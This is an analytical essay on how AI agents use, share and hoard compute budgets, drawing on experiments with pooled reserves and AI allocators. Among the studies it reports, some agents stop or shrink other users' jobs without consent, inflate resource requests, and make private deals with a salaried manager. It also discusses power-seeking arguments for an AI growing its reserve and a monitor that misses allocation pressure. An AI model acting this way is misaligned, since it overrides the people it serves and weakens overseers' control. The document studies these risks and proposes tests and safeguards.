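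The agents in BAGEN worked without a budget limit, so the study can't show whether a larger allowance makes them spend more. It does show that a failing agent would probably use up a larger allowance before giving up. Threatening to refuse it more tokens would not help much, for the same reason that such threats can't deter project leaders who don't know their project will be slow. The centre would do better to check on progress before releasing more tokens.

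### Why a model might fill its budget

Most of the reasons people use up spare time don't apply to a model working on a single question. It doesn't get bored, and it has no reason to fear a tighter target next time unless its training gives it one. It also can't hide an early finish, because the run ends when it answers and the unused tokens remain available to others.

Training can take the place of these motives. Under BudgetThinker's length reward, a model loses reward if it leaves part of its token budget unused, much as an agency can lose the money it doesn't spend. Training that rewards only correct answers creates a weaker incentive to use up the budget, but if it doesn't penalize tokens, any extra check that might catch an error can still improve the model's expected reward.

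Bryan and Locke's explanation that people set their goal by the time available could also apply to models. A number in a prompt gives the model a target, which would explain why Verma's models used somewhat more tokens when asked to use more. The models could not have been saving effort for later or protecting themselves from a manager.

Most of these experiments used questions with a definite answer, which gives a model a natural place to stop. A report or a software clean-up has no such place, so an agent could keep polishing it until its tokens run out. Parkinson's law is more plausible for open-ended work like this, and an organization that gives such work to agents can't rely on results from arithmetic problems.

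### How to test for Parkinson's law in a model

A model would show Parkinson-like behaviour if it used more tokens on the same task when its allowance grew, even though the smaller allowance was already ample and the extra tokens brought no better result. One can measure the response as

ln(ratio of tokens used) ÷ ln(ratio of allowances).

A value of 1 means use grows in proportion to the allowance, and 0 means use doesn't change. Between requests of 256 and 1,024 tokens, the values for Verma's two models are 0.38 and 0.25. But 256 tokens was less than either model needed, so these figures probably overstate any expansion.

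A better test would give agents the same tasks and randomly assign them token allowances of either twice or 20 times what they usually need. Comparing agents that happened to spend different amounts would be misleading, because agents use more tokens on hard tasks and still score worse on them. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) gives this as the most likely explanation for the link between spending and scores in its own data.

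Researchers should tell half of the agents their allowance and have software enforce it silently for the rest. If only the informed agents use more when the allowance is larger, they are probably treating it as a target. If both groups use more, stuck runs are the likelier cause, which the researchers can check by looking separately at the tasks that every agent finished. People who don't know the allowances should judge the quality of the work.

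The test would need only about 35 runs at each allowance to have an 80% chance of detecting a response of 0.1, or 26% more tokens for ten times the allowance. This assumes that token use varies between runs of the same task as much as Bai and colleagues found.

Researchers could also repeat Aronson's experiment by giving an agent a generous or a tight allowance for one task and no stated limit for the next, with the first task still in its working memory. They could test the effect of training by rewarding one copy of a model for using its whole budget and penalizing another copy only for exceeding it. If only the first copy pads its answers to easy questions, the reward caused the padding.

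## AI agents that share a compute budget

AI agents often stop before they have used their whole allowance. The software that manages the budget determines whether other agents can use the rest. It can charge every agent's calls to one shared account or divide the money among the agents at the start.

### Reserving and splitting

The exact cost of a call to a language model isn't known until the call ends, so a program that enforces a strict limit can reserve the most the call could cost before allowing it. If the account holds less than that amount, the program refuses the call. When a call ends, the program charges the actual cost and releases the rest of the reservation. The reservation is a local safety margin that lasts for only one call.

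In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) tested a program of this kind. Over 5,190 calls, its reservations averaged 6.2 times the actual cost, with a median of 2.5 times. Asking the provider to count the tokens first brought reservations close to the actual cost but added about 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call.

In a live test with Claude Haiku 4.5, a budget of five cents paid for 22 of 40 tasks. The program refused the other 18 with nearly a cent left, enough for five more tasks at about 0.18 cents each. It refused them because it had to reserve just over one cent per task, about 5.6 times the actual cost. The total reserved also grows with the number of simultaneous calls. Ten at once would need about ten cents of reservations for less than two cents of work.

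The alternative is to split the budget. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a software library in which an agent that gives work to a sub-agent also gives it part of its own allowance. The library subtracts that part from the parent agent's allowance, so the two can't both spend it. An early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent with 100 tokens could give its sub-agent −50 and end up with 150.

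When a compute budget is split among sub-agents, whatever one doesn't need goes unused unless the program returns it. Suppose the ten AI units in the earlier example divide 1,104 compute-hours equally. In an average month, some units go short by a total of 38 hours while others leave 142 hours idle. If they pool the same 1,104 hours, the total shortage averages about one hour a month.

Khan compared both designs in a small test. Three sub-agents each tried to make one call at the same moment, with a total budget of 60 units, where one unit is a thousandth of a cent. Each call cost 23 units, but the program estimated 31.

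| Design | Calls made | Spent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared account without reservations | 3 | 69 | 9 overspent |
| Shared account with reservations | 1 | 23 | 37 unused |
| Three equal allowances of 20 | 0 | 0 | 60 unused |

Without reservations, all three agents checked the balance before any units were deducted, and each found enough for its call. With reservations, the first agent held 31 of the 60 units, which left too few for either of the others to start. If they had tried again after the first call ended, one more could have run. Equal allowances were each too small for a single call, so none of the budget was used. When Khan raised the total to 100 units, equal allowances let all three agents finish, using 69 units.

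### What goes wrong in practice

Khan also searched the public issue trackers of 21 agent projects and kept 110 reports from 2023 to April 2026. Of these, 63 describe confirmed overruns, and the rest mostly concern missing budget controls. One user lost about $2,150, and another spent $235 in four days. A component meant to monitor an agent used up to two million tokens in a single call.

The most common cause was a retry loop, in which an agent repeats a failing step. It accounted for 27 of the 110 reports. Another 22 concerned costs that users couldn't see properly, 13 concerned prompts that kept growing, and 12 concerned software with no suitable spending limit. Eleven involved work delegated to several agents, where the race in the three-agent test can occur. These counts are rough, because the two people who sorted the reports by cause agreed only moderately.

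The reports describe software faults far more often than they describe agents competing for money. But they can't show whether overspending is more common than unused budget, because Khan searched for terms such as "runaway" and "infinite loop", and few people would file a bug report about an allowance they didn't use.

Many existing budget controls act too late. Khan ran a retry loop under five controls, some that limited the number of steps and some that checked the cost only after each call. All five let the loop exceed its budget in all 30 runs, while reserving money before each call kept it within budget every time. The runs were nearly identical, so they show how overspending can happen but not how often it happens in practice. Reservations are less reliable for reasoning models, because providers may charge for hidden thinking that the output limit doesn't cover.

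### One model dividing a budget among six problems

An agent can also stay within its budget and use it badly. In *R³-Bench*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a model six problems at once, from mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning, and one budget for all of them. The budget was either 20% or 80% of the resources the model had used without a limit. The main results cover six of the eight models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

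The researchers also ran each problem alone with budgets of different sizes. From these results, they calculated how each model could have divided the same total budget to solve the most problems. This division beat the model's own in 71 of 72 comparisons and tied in the other. In the runs without tools, it would have produced an average of 1.16 more correct answers out of six. No real planner could match it, because it depends on knowing in advance how hard each problem is.

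Equal shares are a fairer comparison. With the 80% budget and no tools, equal shares did better than the model's own division for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.7-Max, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8, although the paper's abstract gives the number of models as three. The researchers calculated the equal-share results from recorded solo attempts, without running the six problems with equal shares. They had made several attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt had solved it within a sixth of the budget, so one lucky attempt was enough.

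With the 20% budget, equal shares could be useless. GPT-5.5 would have had between six and 47 tokens per problem, too few for almost any problem. The same failure occurred in Khan's test with allowances of 20 units. When the compute budget is very tight, a planner has to abandon some tasks to finish others.

The models often spent too much on whatever problem came first. With the 20% budget and no tools, the first problem took between 21% and 53% of the output, when an equal share would have been 17%. In the runs with tools, four of the models missed problems they could have afforded mainly because they had spent the money on others. With the 80% budget, four models missed such problems mainly because they stopped after partial progress, so a model that overspent on one problem under a tight budget could still give up too soon under a generous one.

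Wang and colleagues required three models to try every problem once before using more compute on any of them. In programming, this rule raised the average number of correct programs for all three models, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro rising from 2.60 to 4.10. But in abstract reasoning, it cut one model's score from 1.22 to 0.48. A failed test shows where a program needs more work, while a brief attempt at an abstract puzzle may reveal very little.

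### Agents competing for one server

The models in R³-Bench had no rivals. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, set up a competition between five agents that produced images, text, video, code and speech on one server. The server had 20 units of computing power per round, and each agent could request between two and eight. If the requests exceeded 20 in total, each agent received

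request × (20 ÷ total requests)².

The researchers tried three prompts over five rounds. One told agents to put their own work first, another told them to avoid overloading the server first, and the third gave no order of priority. The agents overloaded the server under all three, though less severely when the prompt didn't put their own work first.

The formula explains why instructions had limited success. If every agent asks for four units, each gets four. If one asks for eight, it gets 5.6 and the others get 2.8. If all five ask for eight, each gets only two, but an agent that cuts its request to four gets 1.2. An agent that cares only about its own work should therefore always ask for eight. The allocation rule rewards this overuse, which is much like the inflated orders in the rationing games. The centre could remove the incentive by guaranteeing each agent four units and sharing out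 whatever the others didn't request.

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) suggests that more sophisticated groups of AI agents may share scarce resources less well. In the experiment, seven agents repeatedly chose whether to use a resource or hold back. An agent scored a point if it used the resource when there was room or held back when there wasn't, and lost a point otherwise.

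In the simplest group, each agent chose at random, with the odds set so that average demand equalled capacity. If the resource had room for only one agent, this group would overload it in about 26% of rounds. The most elaborate group combined different models, adjusted its behaviour by trial and error and formed factions. It overloaded the resource in 91.5% of rounds. When there was room for more than about half of the agents, the elaborate groups did better and almost never overloaded it.

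"Intelligence" in the title refers to models that only predicted the next number in a series and had at most 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The random agents also had the correct average demand built in. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for preferring less capable models, though it gives good reason to coordinate access when capacity is scarce.

### Idle capacity beside a queue

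*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* seems to support the opposite conclusion. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave agents a choice between two servers. One had recovered from a failure, but its status report still listed it as unavailable. In the main test, nine agents each had one job and one remaining chance to submit it. The recovered server could take six jobs and the other could take two, so eight of the nine jobs could finish. All the agents then received a report that a job had succeeded on the recovered server.

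| Model | Average jobs finished, out of a possible 8 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.04 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.88 |

The first four models sent nearly every job to the recovered server, which had to reject three jobs while the other server was idle. Gemini sent too many jobs to the smaller server. The agents left capacity unused because they sent too many jobs to the same server, so asking them to be less cautious would not have helped.

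The agents had identical information and couldn't see one another's choices, which made it hard for them to spread out across the two servers. When Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent a different random number, without saying how to use it, the average rose to 7.25 for both Sol and Gemini. Giving all nine agents the same number didn't have this effect. Haiku and Luna hardly changed either way. A central scheduler could have sent seven agents to one server and two to the other.

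In another part of the study, agents were too cautious. In 1,152 choices made before any agent had succeeded on the recovered server, agents that hadn't been told it could recover never tried it. Explaining how the server could recover changed this only when agents also got a more detailed status report. With both, Haiku agents tried the server 99% of the time, compared with 1% when the explanation came with a compact report. An organization that refills its pool during the month should therefore tell agents that an empty balance may be out of date.

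### One agent per user or one for everyone

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested a situation closer to office work. Four to 16 researchers each had a queue of jobs, and all the jobs drew on one overnight token budget too small to finish them all. In some runs one agent served all the researchers, and in others each researcher had a separate agent, with or without a way to send messages. The table shows the value of the finished jobs as a share of the best possible result, averaged over 25 scenarios for Sonnet 5 and 22 for Opus 5.

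| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for everyone | 64% | 32% |
| One agent each, with messages | 30% | 12% |
| One agent each, without messages | 7% | 2% |

All three arrangements shared one budget and differed in who decided how to spend it, so these results aren't evidence against pooling. Even the single agent missed at least a third of the possible value, which is consistent with the poor planning in R³-Bench.

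Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. In teams of four that could send messages, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of GPT-5.6 Sol agents acted at least once. In teams of 16, only 10% and 25% did. The agents that did act often spent tokens on jobs that never finished, and this waste was the factor most strongly associated with the larger teams' low scores.

Some agents went further and stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent. GPT and Qwen agents did this 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than similar runs without it, because stopping a minor job frees tokens for an important one, though the minor job's owner would probably still object.

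The teams improved when Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent with no jobs of its own. With instructions to rank jobs by value, Claude teams of four and eight beat the single agent. In a related test, four agents had to get software changes approved before a deadline. Teams achieved 81% of the possible value with Opus 5 and 78% with Sonnet 5. When the agents learned the manager's order of priority and a lead dropped the last change, both teams reached 97%. Opus 5 agents did about as well without a lead once they knew the order. They had lacked an agreed ranking, which an organization can supply without giving one agent control of everything.

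### Pooled credits for staff and their agents

Companies face the same choice when they pay for their employees' AI tools. In June 2026, GitHub replaced separate allowances with credits pooled across an organization, with optional limits per user. Some companies also capped their staff's AI spending that year.

Suppose ten employees have 100 credits each. In one month, six of them need 50 credits and the other four need 170.

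| Design | Credits used | Credits unused | Need not met | Most that one user's faulty agent could spend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate allowances of 100 | 700 | 300 | 280 | 100 |
| Pool of 1,000 | 980 | 20 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Pool of 1,000, limit of 150 per user | 900 | 100 | 80 | 150 |

A shared pool wastes the fewest credits, but one retry loop could empty it. Limiting each of the ten users to 150 credits protects most of the budget from such a loop and still lets heavy users exceed an equal share. The limits add up to 1,500 credits, which is more than the pool holds, so no user is guaranteed 150.

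Pooling also raises consumption here by 40%, from 700 credits to 980. This costs nothing extra if the company has already paid for all 1,000 credits, but it would raise the bill if the company pays by use. Pooling would reduce the total the company holds only if it then bought fewer credits.

Unlike a prepaid allowance, a spending cap doesn't require the company to pay in advance. If an employee with a monthly cap of $200 spends $80, the other $120 stays in the company's account. That money sits idle only if the finance department has set aside the full $200 for that person. A cap can still be too low for someone with an unusually large project, even when colleagues spend far less than their caps allow.

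These budgets serve people as well as agents. An employee may use credits for a few questions, or start several agents and leave them running overnight. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which more than 10% of users of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, managed at least three agents at once in a given week. Credits may go unused only because someone was on holiday. A person who reaches a limit can often wait or do the task by hand, while an agent stopped halfway may lose its work.

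To find out whether pooling helps, a company would need to record unused credits, refused requests and total spending before and after the change. It should also separate agent use from ordinary chat. A fall in unused credits alone could mean that more useful work got done or that people found more ways to spend them.

### Few of these failures are hoarding

An agent hoards if it holds budget it doesn't need and so keeps it from others. The idle money in Khan's tests came from high cost estimates and a fixed split, although it looks like hoarding in the accounts. A programmer can fix the estimates and the split without changing how the agents behave. Huang's agents asked for too much because the rule rewarded it, so a better rule should help. The agents that chose poorly in R³-Bench and those that left jobs unfinished in the team experiment need to plan better. Excess caution explains why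 the server went untried, and perhaps why some team members were inactive, although they may have been waiting for someone else to decide.

None of these experiments let agents keep an unused allowance for a later task, which is when people have the strongest reason to hoard. Researchers could test whether agents hoard in this situation by giving each one an allowance that carries over, then asking it to return what it doesn't need when another agent runs short. Some agents would expect a refill and others would not. If only the agents that don't expect a refill keep their surplus, they are probably protecting their own future work.

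## Total accumulation when an AI controls the central reserve

A shared reserve lowers the total that an organization holds only if its units give up enough of their own margins. In the example with ten AI units, the local margins total 329 hours, and a shared reserve for units with independent needs takes 104. If each unit still keeps a share *k* of its old margin once the reserve exists,

total accumulation = 329 × *k* + 104.

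The total is 104 hours if the units keep none of their local margins, about 269 if they keep half and 433 if they keep everything. Pooling raises the total once they keep more than 68%. If the units' needs have a correlation of 0.3, the reserve rises to 200 hours and the threshold falls to 39%. If a trigger raises every unit's need in one month out of ten, as in the earlier case, the threshold is below 5%.

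These figures are only illustrative, because nobody seems to have measured how much margin AI units would keep. The formula also assumes the centre ignores the hours units still hold. If the centre could see those hours, it could keep a smaller reserve.

The comparison understates the benefit of pooling in one respect, because local margins would have to total 514 hours to protect all ten units as reliably as the reserve does. Units could keep 80% of those hours before pooling raised the total.

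### Rescues and hours that never come back

Units that expect a rescue may use more computing time, and the reserve itself may grow if nobody takes back what is left over. If average use rises by a share *g*, and *c* hours of old reserve have piled up, then

total accumulation = 329 × *k* + 104 + 1,000 × *g* + *c*.

When units keep half of their margins, a rise of about 6% in their use is enough to cancel the saving.

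The last term can grow quickly. In an average month, the units draw about 24 hours from the reserve and leave 80. If the centre adds 104 hours every month without subtracting what is left over, the reserve will hold about 342 hours in the fourth month. Local margins would accumulate even faster under the same rule, so the problem is the funding rule rather than pooling.

| Case | Local margins | Reserve | Extra use | Carried over | Total |
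|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local margins only | 329 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 329 |
| Units give up everything | 0 | 104 | 0 | 0 | 104 |
| Units keep half | 165 | 104 | 0 | 0 | 269 |
| Units keep half and use 10% more | 165 | 104 | 100 | 0 | 369 |
| Units give up everything, three months of leftovers | 0 | 104 | 0 | 238 | 342 |

The 104-hour reserve also depends on units returning any of their basic 100 hours that they don't need. If they never do, savings in one unit can't offset overruns in another, and the reserve has to be about 146 hours.

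### One allocator instead of ten holders

Pooling can reduce the total safety margin and still concentrate control over it. Before pooling, the largest holder has 33 hours, a tenth of the margin. After pooling, one allocator controls the whole reserve of 104 hours. If the units keep half of their old margins, the allocator has 39% of the total margin and the largest unit has 6%. The reserve is only about 9% of the organization's 1,104 hours, so an allocator that also sets the basic allowances has far more power than one that only handles overruns.

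This hardly matters if the AI follows a fixed rule for every release, such as granting hours in order of request up to a cap. It matters more when the AI can use its own judgement.

If the AI's score depends only on how often it has to refuse a request, a larger reserve always improves the score. A reserve of 104 hours is enough in 95% of months, 147 hours in 99% and 195 hours in 99.9%. If the score also includes a penalty for idle hours, the reserve has a best size, which is 104 hours when the penalty for a missing hour is 19 times the penalty for an idle one. An AI that sets the size of its own reserve can also meet its target by asking for more hours instead of getting better at dividing them.

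Paying an AI manager can also change how it treats its units. In a study by Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, groups of five agents contributed to a common fund under an elected manager who could reward or punish the others. When the manager was unpaid, only Claude and Qwen agents offered private deals, at rates of 20 and 12 per 100 turns. When the manager received a salary, those rates rose to 24 and 26, and Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok agents also began making deals, but GPT-4o agents still made none. These are older models, and the managers had small budgets for rewards and punishments, not a reserve. Still, an organization should be wary of giving an allocator a personal stake in keeping its position.

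An allocator that also works on tasks has a more direct conflict of interest, because each hour it grants to another unit is one it can't use itself.

The organization also needs to see where the hours go, and the allocator's explanations may not be enough to show this. Zhang, Febbo and Saini (2026), in *Language–Action Decoupling*, simulated a trading firm in which an AI manager wrote reviews of two traders and divided a fixed pot of 2.0 units between them. When the firm's founder attached consequences to performance, the average gap between the traders' shares grew from 0.55 to 0.85. Only 0.3% of the manager's messages explicitly threatened to take capital away, so a monitor that searched the messages for threats would have missed most of the change. The evidence for the wider gap is weaker if one of the five pressure levels is excluded, and the study tested only one model. But an auditor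 can easily check allocations as well as messages.

Finally, anyone who can manipulate the allocator can empty the reserve. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) warns of this risk with AI agents that manage company funds, because an agent that responds quickly around the clock can also move real assets quickly after an attack or a configuration error.

### Whether an allocator would build up its reserve

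Some AI safety researchers expect capable AI agents to gather resources whatever their goals, because money and computing time help with almost anything. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, point out that an AI can't run without compute. They expect AIs that manage a company's assets to guard them, audit their subordinates and share control only with AIs that have the same goals. That care would be useful to an organization if the allocator shared its goals, but dangerous otherwise.

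Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, set out the conditions under which the argument holds. Let *V*(*R*) be the best result that an agent can expect with a reserve of *R* hours. If an extra hour costs nothing and removes no existing option, then

*V*(*R* + 1) ≥ *V*(*R*),

because the agent could always leave the extra hour unused. But the two sides may be equal, in which case the agent gains nothing from the extra hour. The conditions also often fail in practice. Acquiring resources takes time, and an allocator that asks for too much may provoke an audit.

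Turner and colleagues proved a stronger result in 2021. In environments with certain symmetries, and under certain assumptions about rewards, optimal behaviour tends to keep options open or increase control over what happens later. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that the result concerns ideal policies and doesn't show that a trained model will behave the same way.

Philosophers disagree about how much the argument predicts. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in it, but notes that we often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. The argument predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which a reserve of 104 compute-hours doesn't provide. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) goes further and argues that none of the leading defences, including the theorems,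 establishes a version strong enough to support fears that AI will take power from humanity.

An allocator with a narrow task may gain nothing from a larger reserve. If its job is to cover 95% of months and idle hours count against it, it does worse with 200 hours than with 104. This argument depends on the reward being well designed, though, and a model may learn something different from what its developers meant to teach it.

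A single pool is also easier to audit than ten hidden margins. An inspector can compare one balance with one record of releases, while a unit can conceal its margin in an inflated estimate of its task's needs. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) points out that an organization that governs all of its agents can reach every part of the system. It can therefore inspect the allocator's records at any time, provided that it kept the right to do so.

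Leaving the margins with the units doesn't guarantee dispersed control either. Ten copies of one model may all decide to keep their spare hours in the same month, even without communicating. Reid and colleagues include the capture of shared infrastructure by groups of agents among the failures they worry about. Ten separate hoards could be harder to find than a single one and just as hard to recover.

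Sharing a reserve with nobody in charge doesn't help much either. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) describes self-defeating overuse by four copies of a model that drew on a common energy reserve, each with instructions to maintain its own supply. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents managing a fishery could make their own rules by proposing them as computer code and voting on them. When fish were plentiful, this raised the chance that all five survived by 22.5 percentage points. The advantage disappeared when there weren't enough fish for all five, which is the kind of shortage where a reserve matters most, because agents wrote rules that would have saved the group and then voted them down.

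### AI allocators that already exist

Researchers have built several systems in which an AI helps to divide a budget. Hamri and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *ZEBRA*, have a language model first estimate how many tokens each phase of a programming job needs for about 50% and about 90% of its possible quality. An ordinary solver then divides the money. It treats the quality of a phase that receives *x* as

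*a*(1 − e^(−*bx*)),

where *a* is the highest quality the phase can reach and *b* is how quickly it gets there. The solver moves money between phases until the last cent adds equally to each.

Suppose *a* = 1 for both phases, *b* is 2 for each cent spent on planning and 0.5 for each cent spent on revising, and the budget is four cents. The best split gives planning about 1.35 cents and revising 2.65, for a combined score of 1.67. An equal split would score 1.61, because the extra money for planning would add little to the score.

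With half the money the jobs would normally cost, the better version of ZEBRA kept 94.4% of the usual quality, while a language model that divided the same budget directly kept 88.1%. ZEBRA assigned 20.1% of the budget to phases that couldn't use it, compared with 30.2% for the language model.

The allocator itself cost about a third as much as the tight budget it divided. When Hamri and Talgam-Cohen paid for it out of the same budget, its advantage on a question-answering task was no longer significant at the tight level, though it held at a looser one. A much simpler rule, which divided money in proportion to each phase's past spending, did about as well as one version of ZEBRA and only slightly worse than the other. An organization with good records of past spending may therefore not need an AI to divide its budget.

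Strict limits also need a check outside the model. *When Local Guarantees Do Not Compose* (2026) tested leading language models on coordinating travel plans under a shared budget. The models released plans that exceeded the budget in 15–30% of cases, though most of these were only slightly over. The paper's own system, which checks shared limits as it plans, released no plan that its validator rejected.

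### No direct test of an AI guarding a reserve

In all of these systems, someone other than the allocator set the total, and the allocator had no reserve to protect. No published experiment appears to have let an AI choose the size of a shared reserve, hold it for other agents and decide when to release it. The nearest evidence comes from an AI that managed a company's cash and another that approved a shop's concessions to customers.

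In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, Han, Qian and colleagues (2026) had eleven models manage the finances of a simulated lending company for 132 months. Each month the model could raise money, update the accounts or do nothing, and the company failed if its cash fell below zero. The paper reports that the company survived in 16% of runs, although the survival rates it lists for the eleven models average 19%. Two finance professionals kept the company going in every run. They built a buffer of more than $150 million before conditions worsened around months 40 to 60, while most of the models had far smaller buffers.

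These models held too little in reserve. Some neglected the task, and GPT-5.4 did nothing in 99% of months. But in the inventory tests described earlier, several models held far too much stock. Models evidently misjudge reserves in both directions, so a manager can't correct for the error without testing the particular model on the particular task.

An AI may also guard a reserve too weakly. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an AI shopkeeper had to ask an AI chief executive for permission to treat customers leniently. The executive refused more than 100 requests but approved about eight times as many as it refused. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, both of which gave up the revenue entirely. Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful caused many of the shop's problems. It also notes that the executive shared the shopkeeper's blind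 spots, since both ran on the same model. A staff member persuaded the shopkeeper that a colleague had been elected chief executive, and the people running the project had to take back control.

Some of the approved requests may have been reasonable, and newer models may be firmer. But an AI allocator like this would give units good reason to expect a bailout, and guarding only against hoarding would not solve that problem.

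Researchers could test for both failures with the ten-unit example, where the right reserve is known. An AI would set the reserve each month and decide on requests, some of which would be inflated. In half of the runs, idle hours would lower its score. If it held far more than 104 hours only in the runs without this penalty, the reward would be the likely cause. If it held too much in both sets of runs, excessive caution or a desire to keep control would be a more plausible cause.

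### Human release authority

A person can approve releases from the reserve, as ministers did for much of London's Olympic contingency. This leaves the final decision to a person but takes time. With basic allowances of 100 hours, five of the ten units will need extra hours in an average month. If the AI can release up to 20 hours to each unit without approval, one or two requests a month will reach a person. With 1,000 units, about 160 requests a month would still reach a person.

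The approver can also approve too many exceptions, so it helps to limit approvals and record them separately. In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation of purchasing agents, an authority that could approve up to 50 exceptions per period restored 93% of normal activity after a burst used up the shared budget. This authority added $75,000 of risk to a limit of $250,000, but the extra risk was visible in the accounts.

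### Expiry and return

The organization can take back any reserve above 104 hours at the end of each month, which stops leftovers from accumulating. But a fixed date gives everyone a reason to spend beforehand, as it does for federal agencies in September. Resets also do little to stop spending that is spread out over time. In the purchasing simulation, 72% of the purchases in a campaign paced over three periods went through.

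Returning hours when each task ends avoids the rush. Khan's software automatically merges a worker agent's unspent budget into the budget of the agent that hired it. The worker doesn't have to agree to the return, but it can still keep its hours by keeping its task open.

### Separate sizing and spending

A person or a separate program can set the size of the reserve while the AI only divides it. The system in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) follows this principle, since its agents can propose work but can't create, settle or refund credit. This separation prevents the AI from enlarging its own reserve, though it can still exaggerate its need when it asks for more. Whoever sets the size may also react too slowly when demand really rises.

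Dividing the roles need not increase the number of tokens the work uses. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for improving computer programs in which one part directs the search, another writes the code and a protected part scores it. A fixed budget limits the number of attempts. The system used about 64% fewer tokens than a rival system with four agents that directed the search and also wrote code. Ai and colleagues attribute the reduction to the separation of roles, but the two systems also differed in other ways.

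More elaborate divisions can be expensive. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) proposes an investment fund with, for example, 13 agents for one treasury: five to suggest actions, seven to assess the risks and one to carry out approved decisions without any discretion. If all the agents ran on the same model, they might approve the same mistakes.

### Several smaller pools

An organization can also split the reserve among several allocators. The table shows how many hours each pool needs to cover its own units in 95% of months.

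| Pools for ten units | Total, independent needs | Total, correlation of 0.3 | Largest holder's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 104 | 200 | 100% |
| Two | 147 | 218 | 50% |
| Five | 233 | 265 | 20% |
| Ten, all local | 329 | 329 | 10% |

Splitting the reserve into two pools adds 41% to the total when units' needs are independent, but only 9% when their correlation is 0.3. The increase is smaller because pooling reduces the total less when units tend to run short together.

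Capping how much each unit can draw also protects a pool without dividing it. When Mohammadi and Bindschaedler limited each agent to 5% of the shared budget, an attacker who split one large transfer into many small ones could move only $200,000 instead of $459,000. The cap does not restrain the allocator, and it may keep a unit with an unusually large but genuine need from drawing enough.

Splitting the reserve into two pools divides control only if their allocators can act differently. If both run on the same model with the same instructions, one manipulative request may work on both, and the organization will have added 43 extra hours without gaining much protection. Using different models or putting a person in charge of one pool would help, but the organization would have to maintain two systems.
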